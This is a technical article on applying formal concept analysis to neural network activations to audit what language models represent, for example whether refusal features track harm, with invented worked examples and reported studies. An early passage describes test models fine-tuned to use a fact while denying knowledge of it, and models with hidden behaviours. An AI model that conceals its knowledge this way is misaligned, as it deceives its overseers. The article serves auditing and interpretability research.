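# Attribute implications from neural activations as evidence in audits of safety-relevant model knowledge

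## Concept lattices and attribute implications on a small table of activations

Formal concept analysis is a branch of applied lattice theory. It starts from a table of yes-or-no entries, with objects as rows and attributes as columns, and produces a hierarchy of concepts and a list of rules of the form "whatever has A also has B". Each concept is a group of objects together with the attributes they share. Vargas-García and Wachtel (2024), in *FCA Using the Concept Explorer in 2024*, trace the field to a research group that Rudolf Wille led in Darmstadt around 1980. Their introductory example is a table of nine planets, including Pluto, with columns for size, distance from the sun and moons. One of its rules is that every medium-sized planet is far from the sun and has a moon, and two planets, Uranus and Neptune, satisfy its condition.

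The method works whatever the rows and columns stand for, so the rows can be inputs to a neural network and the columns can be internal signals that are either active or inactive on each input. A rule then means that one set of signals never occurs without another. An auditor might use such rules to investigate whether a language model's refusals are tied to harm or merely to the topic of chemistry. Researchers have begun to apply the definitions to neural networks. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses them for language models, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) pairs human concepts with sets of neurons.

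### Neurons, features and the aim of an audit

A neural network turns an input into a vector of numbers and passes that vector through a series of maps, some of them linear up to a constant shift and some not. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as one output coordinate of one of the linear maps, and its activation as the value it takes on a given input. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is written in French", an example from *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). On the simplest account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

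A network can represent more features than it has neurons, so features and neurons need not match one to one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this with colour. Red, green and blue can share a plane as three directions at equal angles, and as long as at most two of them are present, each point still determines the mixture. If the plane's two axes are neurons, each neuron responds to more than one colour. Such a neuron is polysemantic, and its column in a table would mix several concepts. Researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, hoping that each feature stands for one thing.

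An audit of model knowledge examines what a model represents, including what it does not state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, built test cases by fine-tuning models to use a fact while denying that they know it. One model answered personal questions as if the user were a woman, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. A second language model then tried to guess the secret. SAE features raised its success rate, but by less than the best techniques that did not use the fine-tuned model's internals, such as writing the beginning of that model's answer and letting it continue.

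Tools of this kind give the auditor lists of features. *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours, ranks the SAE features at each position in 50 held-out prompts and gives its auditing agent the 50 strongest. Together, such lists form a table with a row for each position and a column for each feature. An auditor can see from a single list that a feature fired, but has to compare rows to learn that it never fires without some other feature. Formal concept analysis is a systematic way to make that comparison.

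### The table and its two operators

The following example uses invented activations. Its objects are six prompts, and its attributes are four features, each active or inactive on each prompt: chemistry (c), fiction (f), harm (h) and refusal (r).

| Prompt | c | f | h | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a question about acids | × | | | |
| 2: a request for a poison gas recipe | × | | × | × |
| 3: a request for help with stalking | | | × | × |
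| 4: a bedtime story | | × | | |
| 5: a story about a chemist | × | × | | |
| 6: a story about a burglary | | × | × | |

A table like this is a formal context. In the notation of *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis Part 1* (Kuznetsov, 2019), it is a triple (G, M, I), where G is the set of objects, M is the set of attributes, and I is the relation that holds between an object and an attribute when the object has the attribute. Strings of letters below are shorthand for sets, so chr means {c, h, r}.

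The column names are for convenience, and in a real audit they would be guesses. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, treat the automatic description of a feature as a hypothesis and check it against held-out examples, altered prompts and interventions. Felde and Stumme (2022), in *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts*, point out that the standard reading of an empty cell is that the object lacks the attribute or that it does not matter whether the object has it. They use an empty cell only for "lacks the attribute" and a question mark for "unknown". The example follows them, so an empty cell means that the feature was inactive.

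Two derivation operators, both written with a prime, connect rows and columns. For a set A of objects, A′ is the set of attributes that all objects in A share. For a set B of attributes, B′ is the set of objects that have every attribute in B:

A′ = {m ∈ M : every g in A has m}

B′ = {g ∈ G : g has every m in B}

Prompts 2 and 3 share only harm and refusal, so {2, 3}′ = hr. Chemistry is active on prompts 1, 2 and 5, so c′ = {1, 2, 5}. Enlarging a set never enlarges its derivation, since an added object can only remove shared attributes and an added attribute can only remove matching objects.

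Applying the operators in turn to a set of attributes B gives its closure B″, which contains all attributes shared by every object that has B. For refusal, r′ = {2, 3} and {2, 3}′ = hr, so the closure of r is hr, meaning that harm is active wherever refusal is. A closure always contains the original set, adding attributes to that set never removes any from the closure, and closing a second time changes nothing. A set that equals its own closure is called closed.

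No prompt has both fiction and refusal, so (fr)′ is empty. Every object in an empty set has all four attributes, since the set contains no object that could lack one. The closure of fr is therefore cfhr, the whole attribute set. One of the rules below depends on this case.

### Nine concepts and their lattice

A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of objects A is its extent and the set of attributes B is its intent. Each determines the other, and neither can grow unless the other shrinks. If we move its rows and columns next to each other in the table, a formal concept is a block of crosses that no other row or column can extend.

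Intersecting rows is a shorter way to find all concepts of the example than closing each of the sixteen subsets of {c, f, h, r}. Kuznetsov notes that the attributes common to a set of objects are the intersection of those objects' rows, so the intents are exactly the sets obtained by intersecting rows. The six rows give the intents c, chr, hr, f, cf and fh. Intersecting hr with fh adds h, and intersecting c with f adds the empty set. By convention, intersecting no rows gives the full set cfhr. Further intersections give nothing new.

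| Intent | Extent |
|---|---|
| ∅ | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| c | 1, 2, 5 |
| f | 4, 5, 6 |
| h | 2, 3, 6 |
| hr | 2, 3 |
| cf | 5 |
| fh | 6 |
| chr | 2 |
| cfhr | none |

Ordering these nine concepts by inclusion of their extents gives the concept lattice. The concept with all six prompts is at the top and the one with none is at the bottom. Chemistry, fiction and harm are side by side on the level below the top. Refusal first appears under harm, in the concept with intent hr, and the concept with intent chr is under that one.

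The basic theorem of the field guarantees that the order is a complete lattice, so any collection of concepts has a most general concept below all of them (the meet) and a most specific one above all of them (the join). The extent of the meet is the intersection of the concepts' extents. Chemistry has the extent {1, 2, 5} and harm has {2, 3, 6}, so their meet is ({2}, chr), whose intent includes refusal although neither of the original intents does. The intent of the join is the intersection of the concepts' intents. The concepts for prompts 5 and 6 have the intents cf and fh, which share f, so their join is the fiction concept, whose extent also includes prompt 4.

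A context with d attributes has at most 2ᵈ concepts, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* notes for d neurons. The table here has four attributes, so it could have up to sixteen concepts, and it has nine. The bound hardly matters at this size, but it becomes very important for an SAE with thousands of features.

### Implications, support and confidence

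An attribute implication A → B holds in a context when every object with all attributes in A also has all attributes in B. We can check this by comparing extents, since the implication holds exactly when A′ ⊆ B′. We can also compute the closure A″, since Felde and Stumme (2021) note in *Triadic Exploration and Exploration with Multiple Experts* that the implication holds exactly when B ⊆ A″. For single attributes, a entails b when a → b holds. In the example, refusal entails harm because h is in the closure of r.

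Support and confidence are the usual measures of the evidence for a rule. The support of a set of attributes is the number or share of objects that have all of them. The confidence of a rule is the share of objects satisfying its premise that also satisfy its conclusion. The set hr has support 2, or one third of the prompts. Both prompts with refusal also have harm, so r → h has confidence 1. The converse h → r has confidence 2/3, because one of the three prompts with harm lacks refusal. An implication holds only if it has no exceptions, so h → r does not hold, though analysts often accept such a rule in a weaker sense.

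With 16 possible premises and 16 possible conclusions, even this small table has 256 possible implications, of which 127 hold. Of those 127, 81 are trivial because the premise already contains the conclusion. The other 46 contain redundancies. *Average Size of Implicational Bases* (2018) gives the simplest case: if a → c holds, then ab → c also holds and adds no information.

The Armstrong rules describe what follows from what. For any sets of attributes X, Y, Z and W:

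1. X → X always holds.
2. If X → Y holds, then X ∪ Z → Y holds.
3. If X → Y and Y ∪ Z → W hold, then X ∪ Z → W holds.

Each of these rules derives only valid implications from valid ones. Kuznetsov also proves the converse, that the three rules can derive every implication that follows from a given set. For example, applying the third rule to r → h and fhr → c, with X = r, Y = h, Z = fr and W = c, gives fr → c.

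### Three rules that generate the rest

An implication basis is a set of valid implications, none of them redundant, from which every valid implication of the context follows. A context can have several bases. The stem base, also called the Duquenne–Guigues basis, has the fewest implications, and its premises are called pseudo-intents. A pseudo-intent is a set of attributes P that is not closed but contains the closure of every pseudo-intent that is a proper subset of P. This definition is recursive but not circular, because it refers only to smaller sets.

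*Attribute Exploration of Gene Regulatory Processes* (Wollbold, 2011) describes the search, which starts with the empty set, goes on to single attributes, and then moves to larger sets. Nine of the sixteen subsets in the example are closed, so they drop out immediately and leave seven.

| Set | Closure | Pseudo-intent? |
|---|---|---|
| r | hr | yes; it has no smaller pseudo-intent inside it |
| ch | chr | yes; c and h are both closed |
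| cr | chr | no; it contains r but lacks h |
| fr | cfhr | no; it contains r but lacks h |
| cfh | cfhr | no; it contains ch but lacks r |
| cfr | cfhr | no; it contains r but lacks h |
| fhr | cfhr | yes; it contains r, and h is there too |

Each pseudo-intent P gives one rule, with P as the premise and the attributes that the closure adds as the conclusion. The stem base of the example is therefore

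r → h,  ch → r,  fhr → c.

These three rules yield all 127 valid implications. Kuznetsov proves by contradiction that the stem base is complete in general. Suppose that X → Y holds in the context but does not follow from the stem base. Let D be the set obtained from X by adding the conclusions of applicable stem-base rules until nothing changes. Some attribute of Y is missing from D although it belongs to the closure D″, so D is not closed. D also contains the closure of every pseudo-intent strictly inside it, because the rule for that pseudo-intent has already been applied. D is therefore a pseudo-intent, and the stem base must contain the rule D → D″. That rule would have added the missing attribute, which is a contradiction.

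No basis for this example has fewer than three rules. *LinCbO* (2020), which presents a fast algorithm for the stem base, states the general theorem that the stem base of a finite context has the fewest rules of any basis. For each set that is not closed, a basis needs a rule that the set violates. For r, the only candidate is r → h in some form. The set fhr respects that rule, so it needs another one. The set ch shares nothing with r and only h with fhr, and h alone entails nothing further, so ch needs a third. Computing the stem base can be slow even when it is small. *Completeness of Canonical Closure Representations Is coNP-Complete* (Babin, 2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds the stem base of every context in time polynomial in the combined size of input and output.

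The form of the rules depends partly on the choice of basis. Kuznetsov describes a second basis, whose premises are the sets with a closure that their smaller subsets do not already account for. It is direct, meaning that a single pass over the rules computes any closure. For the six prompts it consists of r → h, ch → r and fr → ch. It is logically equivalent to the stem base, but it has fr → ch in place of fhr → c, and the shorter premise makes it easier to see that something is odd about fiction and refusal.

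### Reading the rules as an auditor

The implication r → h holds because the harm feature is active on both prompts where the refusal feature is active. Equivalently, the refusal feature is inactive on every prompt where the harm feature is inactive, which would reassure an auditor worried about needless refusals. The arrow means only that the prompts with refusal active are a subset of those with harm active, not that refusal causes harm. If either feature causes the other, it is presumably harm that causes refusal. A single spurious cross for refusal in the bedtime story's row would replace r → h with the weaker cr → h. Felde and Stumme warned in their 2021 paper that small changes in the data can lead to a very different set of rules.

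Harm does not entail refusal, because in prompt 6, the burglary story, harm is active and refusal is not. Whether that is a fault depends on the prompt. A crime story may well deserve an answer, or fiction may be a way around the model's safeguards. The table isn't enough to decide which, but it shows the auditor which prompt to read.

Only prompt 2 supports the rule ch → r (chemistry together with harm always brings refusal), which looks like the finding an auditor would most want to report. Its confidence is 1, as it would be if ten thousand prompts supported it, and the rules don't record how many prompts support them. Wollbold describes a reduction that deletes every row equal to an intersection of other rows. In the example, it removes prompts 1 and 4, a third of the data, without changing the nine intents or three rules. Adding a thousand copies of prompt 2 would not change them either.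 An audit report therefore has to give the support next to each rule. Concept Explorer, the program that Vargas-García and Wachtel describe, prints it there and shows in red any rule that no object supports.

The rule fhr → c would appear in red. Literally, it means that whenever the model refuses harmful fiction, the fiction is about chemistry, which is absurd. The rule holds because no prompt has f, h and r together, so there is no counterexample, and any other conclusion would hold for the same reason. Every refused prompt in this table is also harmful, so the rule follows from the fact that fiction and refusal never occur together.

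A rule with support zero shows that the attributes in its premise never occur together in the table, but not why. Wollbold's thesis includes a table of the states a computer can pass through while its user sets up a wireless card, either with a Linux driver or with a Windows driver and a helper program that makes it work under Linux. One rule with support zero has the Linux driver and the helper program in its premise. Wollbold could read this as exclusion because he knew how the installation works and that the two procedures are alternatives. Even so, the table produced a false rule that the Windows driver implies the helper program, until he added the missing case of a user who downloads the driver first.

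Six prompts do not give an auditor that kind of knowledge. The model may have learned to treat stories as harmless, so that refusal never fires on them, or perhaps nobody wrote a story harmful enough to trigger it. One new prompt with the attributes f, h and r would refute the rule, while r → h and ch → r would still hold. When a rule has no support, it therefore makes sense to look for such a counterexample.

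Besides entailment, two other relations between attributes matter in an audit, and they are easy to confuse. Two attributes are distinguishable in a context when their closures differ, or equivalently, when some object has one but not the other. They are mutually exclusive when no object has both. All four attributes are distinguishable in the six prompts, since the closures of c, f, h and r are c, f, h and hr respectively. Only fiction and refusal are mutually exclusive. Chemistry and fiction, for example, occur together in prompt 5, and harm and refusal occur together in two prompts.

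When someone reports that a model "keeps harm and refusal separate", the evidence usually supports only the weaker claim that the two signals are not identical. In the example, even this depends on one prompt. Without the burglary story, harm and refusal would both have the extent {2, 3}, and both closures would be hr. Kuznetsov describes the routine practice of keeping one of the columns with equal extents and dropping the others, since the lattice has the same shape either way. An auditor, however, would have no basis in such a table for naming one column "harm" and the other "refusal".

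If the cells are correct, adding prompts cannot undo an observed difference between two attributes, because the prompt that separates them stays in the table. New prompts can remove entailments and exclusions but cannot create or restore them, since each new prompt may be a counterexample and earlier counterexamples remain. An entailment is therefore provisional as long as some prompts are untested.

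### Five premises of the audit argument

These implications describe a table, but an auditor wants to draw conclusions about a model. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. At the lowest level, some decoder predicts the feature from the activations better than a guess that ignores them. At the fifth, intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the pathway that the claim names. At the sixth, an account in terms of features predicts the results of changes that were not used to fit it. A cross in a table needs only the lower levels of evidence. The claim "the model refuses because it recognises harm" needs evidence near the top, which adding more crosses cannot provide. Wu and Che make a similar distinction for single features, counting activity on a prompt as evidence about the model under audit only in combination with something else, such as a response to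 intervention.

An argument that leads from implications to a finding about safety-relevant knowledge therefore needs five premises:

1. The attributes are faithful, so that a cross under "harm" means that the model represents harm on that input and an empty cell means that it does not.
2. The rules are computable for the number of inputs and features that a real audit involves.
3. The rules are robust to noise, so that a few wrong cells neither create nor destroy the ones on which the auditor relies.
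4. The rules are valid beyond the sample, on inputs that the auditor did not try.
5. The rules are relevant to behaviour, so that a tie between two features in the activations makes a difference to what the model does.

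## Turning neuron activations into yes-or-no attributes

The crosses in the table of six prompts were given, but real neurons output numbers, so an analyst has to decide whether an activation of 0.37 counts as active. In this step, called conceptual scaling, the analyst replaces each column of numbers with one or more yes-or-no columns. Whether a cross is faithful therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the network.

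### Thresholds and paired attributes

The simplest scaling gives each neuron one threshold, δ, and puts a cross in the table wherever the activation exceeds it. This discards the size of the activation, so a value barely above δ gets the same cross as one a hundred times larger. The table also has no column for inactivity. An empty cell can refute a rule, but inactivity can't be a condition or conclusion of one, so the table cannot yield "whenever the harm neuron is inactive, the fiction neuron is active".

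Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, use two columns per neuron, n for activations above δ and n̄ for activations at or below it. Every input has exactly one of the two, so rules can also mention inactivity. This doubles the width of the table, and with sixteen neurons the extra columns made their lattices about twenty times larger. Many of the additional rules are redundant for a human reader, since r → h holds exactly when h̄ → r̄ does. Pairing also counts a shared lack as something in common, so the lattice groups a sonnet with a tax question because both have h̄.

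This invented example shows how much depends on δ. Suppose a refusal neuron is clearly active on prompts 1 and 2 and inactive on prompt 3, and a harm neuron has activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 on the same prompts.

| Threshold for harm | Prompts with h | r → h | h → r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1, 2, 3 | holds | fails |
| 0.5 | 1, 2 | holds | holds |
| 0.7 | 1 | fails | holds |

The three rows show the same network at different thresholds. At 0.5, the two attributes entail each other, so an auditor could not tell them apart. Raising the threshold to 0.7 removes the harm cross from prompt 2, which then has refusal without harm. Lowering it to 0.1 adds a harm cross to prompt 3, which then has harm without refusal.

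Raising a neuron's threshold shrinks its extent, which can destroy rules that have the neuron in their conclusion and create rules that have it in their premise. At a threshold of 0.9 or more, no prompt has h, so h entails everything with support zero. Below 0.2, every prompt has h, so everything entails h. An analyst who wants a particular rule can often get it by adjusting the threshold, perhaps without noticing.

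It would help to report the range of thresholds over which a rule holds, because a rule that holds only within a narrow range is weak evidence about the model. Here r → h holds for every threshold below 0.6, and h → r holds for every threshold from 0.2 upwards. Checking this takes more work for a rule with several neurons, because each neuron has its own threshold and the thresholds interact.

### Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex

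Neuroscientists had the same problem with spikes from biological neurons. In *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, Endres and Földiák (2008) built formal contexts from recordings of 26 cells in a macaque's STSa, a temporal lobe area containing cells that respond to faces. The monkey watched a sequence of images, each shown for 55 milliseconds with no gap between them. The 1,704 images included human and monkey heads, fruit, landscapes and cartoons. Each cell's test used 600 or 1,200 of these and showed each image between one and fifteen times.

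At that speed, the response to one image runs into the response to the next, so there is no obvious time window for counting spikes or cut-off for calling a cell "active". Endres and Földiák used a Bayesian method that considers all windows and cut-offs together and gives more weight to those whose split into low and high counts best predicts which image the monkey saw. The method gives the probability that a response belongs to the high group, and the cell gets a cross for that image if the probability is above 0.5. It also gives the probability that a cell's spikes carry no information about the images. Endres and Földiák dropped any cell for which this probability was above one in a million, as well as cells whose response timing remained too uncertain. Not every cell was recorded for every image, so they selected two complete tables, one with 364 images and 13 cells and the other with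 600 images and 12 cells.

This method would appeal to an auditor because its criterion for choosing the threshold is independent of the rules that might result. But it requires labels for the activations to predict, and in an audit the choice of labels would also have to be defended.

Endres and Földiák also studied how the share of active neurons shapes a lattice. They generated random tables of ten images and ten neurons in which each image activated one neuron (a local code), two neurons (a sparse code) or five (a dense code). The local code gave ten unrelated concepts between the top and bottom of the lattice. No two neurons are active together in such a table, so every nontrivial implication has zero support. The dense code gave a much larger and taller lattice, and many of its concepts introduced no image or neuron of their own and came only from overlaps between rows. Raising the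 thresholds in a real table moves it from the dense end towards the local one, so an auditor who sets them very high will find almost no rules with support. Very low thresholds produce many overlaps that may mean little.

In the real data, one part of the lattice for 13 cells contained only faces. Its upper concepts had three cells in their intents and introduced human and cartoon faces. Lower concepts mostly introduced single monkey faces, and the lowest had seven cells in their intents. Endres and Földiák take this to indicate that the monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than it represents humans. In the lattice for 12 cells, the concepts for faces and for "roundish" things shared a subconcept whose images were both. Ordinary hierarchical clustering would miss this overlap, because a tree gives each group only one parent.

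They ran two checks, which they describe as preliminary. When they randomly reassigned the images to the recorded responses, the lattice kept its shape, but an observer who did not know the background could no longer name its concepts. They then raised the probability required for a cross from 0.5 to 0.7. The face and round structures survived, though some images moved up in the lattice because they had lost crosses. This result is more encouraging for concepts than for implications, because a group of faces is still recognizable after one image moves, but a single lost cross can break an implication.

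A name may also apply to a group of neurons rather than to a single one. Priss, who wrote another version of the study with Endres and Földiák, considers in *Conceptual Alignment with Formal Concept Analysis* what neurons must be like for such lattices to have nameable concepts. Priss infers that each neuron has a core group of stimuli but also reacts to others outside it, and that no two neurons have exactly the same pattern. The neurons in an intent can then jointly pick out faces even if none of them does so alone, in which case it would be a mistake to label a single neuron's column "face".

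### Image classifiers before and after thresholding

Hirth and Hanika measured how much of an artificial network survives the step from numbers to crosses. They work with the last hidden layer, whose activations the network combines linearly to score each class. Their object view is a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, filled with activations. Their class view has a row for each class and contains the weight from each neuron to that class. If O(g) is the row of input g and W(c) the row of class c, the network's score for c is

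O(g) · W(c) + b,

where b is a constant for the class. Both kinds of row have one entry per neuron, so inputs and classes lie in the same space, and we can classify an input by finding the class row nearest to it. Fidelity is the share of inputs for which this nearest-neighbour rule picks the same class as the network.

Hirth and Hanika tested 24 networks from the TensorFlow library, all trained on ImageNet photographs, on 100,000 test images. With Euclidean distance and the original numbers, fidelity was at least 0.88 for every network except the compact MobileNetV1, which reached 0.575. Fidelity was lower with cosine similarity, and for ResNet152V2 it fell from 0.999 to 0.314. They also compared the networks by the distances between their rows and found that similar architectures often cluster together.

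The thresholded view uses paired attributes, with δ set to zero for both activations and weights. Each ImageNet row below describes a single network. The last row gives the range across small networks with 16 to 512 neurons in the last hidden layer, trained for the study on Fruits-360, a collection of images of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables.

| Network | Activation function | Fidelity with numbers | Fidelity with crosses |
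|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ReLU | 0.945 | 0.552 |
| DenseNet201 | ReLU | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| ResNet152V2 | ReLU | 0.999 | 0.000 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Swish | 0.944 | 0.758 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | Swish | 0.985 | 0.957 |
| Small fruit networks | Tanh | 0.983 to 0.998 | 0.943 to 0.978 |

The activation function is the last operation a neuron applies to its value. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, Swish is similar but smooth and allows slightly negative values, and Tanh maps values to between −1 and 1. Sixteen of the 24 ImageNet networks use ReLU, and for twelve of those the thresholded view had a fidelity below 0.04. All eight Swish networks did better, and their fidelity rose steadily from the smallest network to the largest.

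Hirth and Hanika attribute this to the lack of negative values, which makes it hard to give n̄ a sensible meaning. A ReLU neuron with activation zero adds nothing to any class's score, whatever its weight. After thresholding, however, the neuron has the attribute n̄, which counts as agreement with every class whose weight for that neuron is zero or negative. Inactive neurons therefore influence the nearest-neighbour rule as much as the most active ones, even though they don't affect the network's decision.

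This can't be the whole explanation, because the small ReLU networks for fruit still reached about 0.80 to 0.90. Networks with no activation function, whose values split evenly around zero, reached only 0.56 to 0.82, so an even split is evidently not enough. Tanh separated positive and negative values most clearly, and if most activations lie near either end of its range, replacing them with a cross or an empty cell discards little. Hirth and Hanika also tried means, medians and density estimates as thresholds, and zero consistently gave good fidelity. They recommend Tanh, but auditors can rarely choose the activation function of the model they audit.

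Even where fidelity was zero, every ImageNet class had a unique row of crosses in the class view, but the crosses no longer placed images near the right classes. Distinct rows are therefore poor evidence that the attributes are faithful.

The converse problem appeared when Hirth and Hanika trained five larger fruit classifiers with Tanh layers, ending in 16 neurons. Fidelity with crosses was between 0.964 and 0.997. A decision tree could learn almost nothing from the numbers, but when it used the crosses it agreed with the networks on 88% to 99% of images. However, one network had identical crosses for a kind of cherry and for plum, and another had identical crosses for two kinds of apple, even though both networks had a fidelity above 0.99. Losing one distinction barely changes an average over 131 classes, but an audit may be about a single distinction, such as the one between harm and refusal.

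### Naming neurons from background knowledge

An auditor can't tell what a column called "neuron 13" means, even if every cross in it is right. Hirth and Hanika looked for descriptions in a second table of human knowledge about each fruit, which lists its shape, colour and scientific classification, the last taken from Wikipedia. They used subgroup discovery, a search for combinations of properties that fit a given group unusually well, to match neurons to properties and properties to neurons.

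In one of their examples, fruits that are not brown, stained, orange or star-shaped have neuron 13 below its threshold. In another, a fruit with neurons 9, 13 and 14 all below their thresholds is orange with a confidence of about 0.54. The two rules are compatible because the first goes from attributes to an activation and the second from activations to an attribute. Together they show that a low activation in neuron 13 can't be read as "not orange". The second rule is also far from an implication, since only about 54% of the fruits that meet its condition are orange.

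In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) automated the naming on a larger scale and then tested the names on new images. They examined the 64 neurons in a late layer of a classifier for ten kinds of scene, using 1,370 images with annotated objects. For each neuron, they collected the images that brought it to at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that left it at 20% or less. A reasoning program then searched about two million categories from Wikipedia for a label that covered the active images and excluded the inactive ones. They left out images between these thresholds, which kept doubtful cases out of the search. In a table for formal concept analysis, the analyst can exclude such cases only by marking the cells as unknown or dropping the rows.

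The labels fitted the original images almost perfectly. To test them on new images, Dalal and colleagues searched the web for each label and accepted it if at least 80% of the resulting images activated the neuron strongly.

| Label | Fit on original images | Active on images of the label | Active on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| crosswalk | 0.994 | 89% | 29% |
| building | 0.997 | 89% | 72% |
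| road | 0.984 | 100% | 74% |
| dishcloth and toaster | 0.999 | 16% | 39% |

The last label had the best fit of the four but failed completely. "Building" passed because the test ignores the neuron's activity on other images. The rule building → neuron has a confidence of 0.89, but an auditor reads the column in the other direction, from neuron to building, and that rule is much weaker. If this column were labeled "building", most of the rows without a building would have crosses in it.

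### Whether single neurons are fit to be attributes

Hirth and Hanika's method does not cover transformers, the architecture of current language models, because it assumes a network with a single well-defined last hidden layer for each input. A transformer computes activations at every position in a text, so the analyst has to decide what a row represents. A row can be one position, as in the feature lists of AuditBench, or a whole prompt, with the activations combined over its positions. If the analyst takes the maximum over a prompt, two neurons that fire on different sentences count as active together. The class view is also an obstacle because its rows would be possible next tokens, and none of those means "refuses".

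Even if the analyst settles on rows, it is disputed whether a language model's neurons can serve as columns. Anthropic (2023) stated the older view that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. It gave the example of a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. If that is typical, a cross in a neuron's column means "cat or car or something else", and rules between such columns cannot be usefully interpreted.

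In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who had helped to establish that view, argued that the field had misread its evidence. He now thinks that the cat and car neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He argues that much of what looks like a mixture grew from a single origin. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself".

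*Media Monitor* also reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton's objection concerns whole networks, but a formal context requires only a few dozen columns with dependable names, provided they include the concepts under audit.

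Cammarata's figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Its column means "Titanic" at a high threshold and something like "ships and their age" at a low one, so one has to choose a column's name and threshold together.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give some guidance on where to put the threshold. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that routes each token to a few of its many expert subnetworks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their effect above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. This suggests giving each neuron two columns, "strongly positive" and "strongly negative", and none for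 activations in between. Hirth and Hanika's n̄ is a poor substitute for the second column because it groups strongly negative activations with those near zero. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Those percentiles may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell with model size, from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Cutting at the 3rd and 97th percentiles would leave out many activations that these models rely on.

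Other researchers have compared neurons with the learned features meant to replace them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Using neurons would spare the auditor a second network and its errors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

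A neuron could contribute one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another, never both at once, and its column in the formal context would still have a cross in both rows. Shone and Dunlap's example shows how hard such a column is to name. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on a prompt about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its automated description, which is based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John. An auditor who saw only the first prompt might name the column "password cracking" and then find an implication from the Gospels to password cracking. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, so a table that counts only positive values as active would have empty cells for both prompts.

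In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. So where labels exist, a trained classifier will usually fill the "harm" column more accurately than a neuron.

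Empty cells need more cautious interpretation than crosses. In Part 1, Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. If a model spreads its knowledge this way, one inactive neuron is weak evidence that the model does not represent the concept on that input, and a rule that fails because of one empty cell may have failed only for that neuron.

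## How large lattices and implication bases become

Even with a correct table, an auditor still has to compute the rules. The six prompts gave nine concepts and three rules, but both numbers can grow exponentially with the size of the table. Either the lattice or the basis can be large while the other is small.

### Bounds on the number of concepts

Since the extent and intent of a concept determine each other, a context can't have more concepts than there are sets of objects, or more than there are sets of attributes. For |G| objects and |M| attributes, the number of concepts is at most

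2^min(|G|, |M|).

A square table in which each object lacks exactly one attribute, a different one each time, reaches this bound. For any set B of attributes, the objects that have all of B are those whose missing attribute is outside B. Each attribute outside B is missing from one of these objects, so they all share only the attributes in B. Every set of attributes is therefore closed. Such a table with 40 rows and 40 columns has 1,600 cells but about 1.1 trillion concepts.

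If each of n neurons has two attributes, one for activations above the threshold and one for the rest, the table has 2n columns and the general bound allows up to 4ⁿ concepts. The actual maximum is 3ⁿ + 1. Each input has exactly one attribute from each pair, so the intent of a concept with at least one input can contain at most one attribute from each pair. This leaves three options per neuron (the first attribute, the second or neither) and therefore up to 3ⁿ intents. The concept with no inputs, whose intent is the full attribute set, adds one more. A table that contains all 2ⁿ activation patterns reaches this maximum.

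A table of SAE features has far more columns, but only a few features are active on each input. Suppose that at most k are. Any intent with an input in its extent is a subset of that input's row, and a row with k crosses has 2ᵏ subsets. The number of intents is therefore at most

(inputs × 2ᵏ) + 1,

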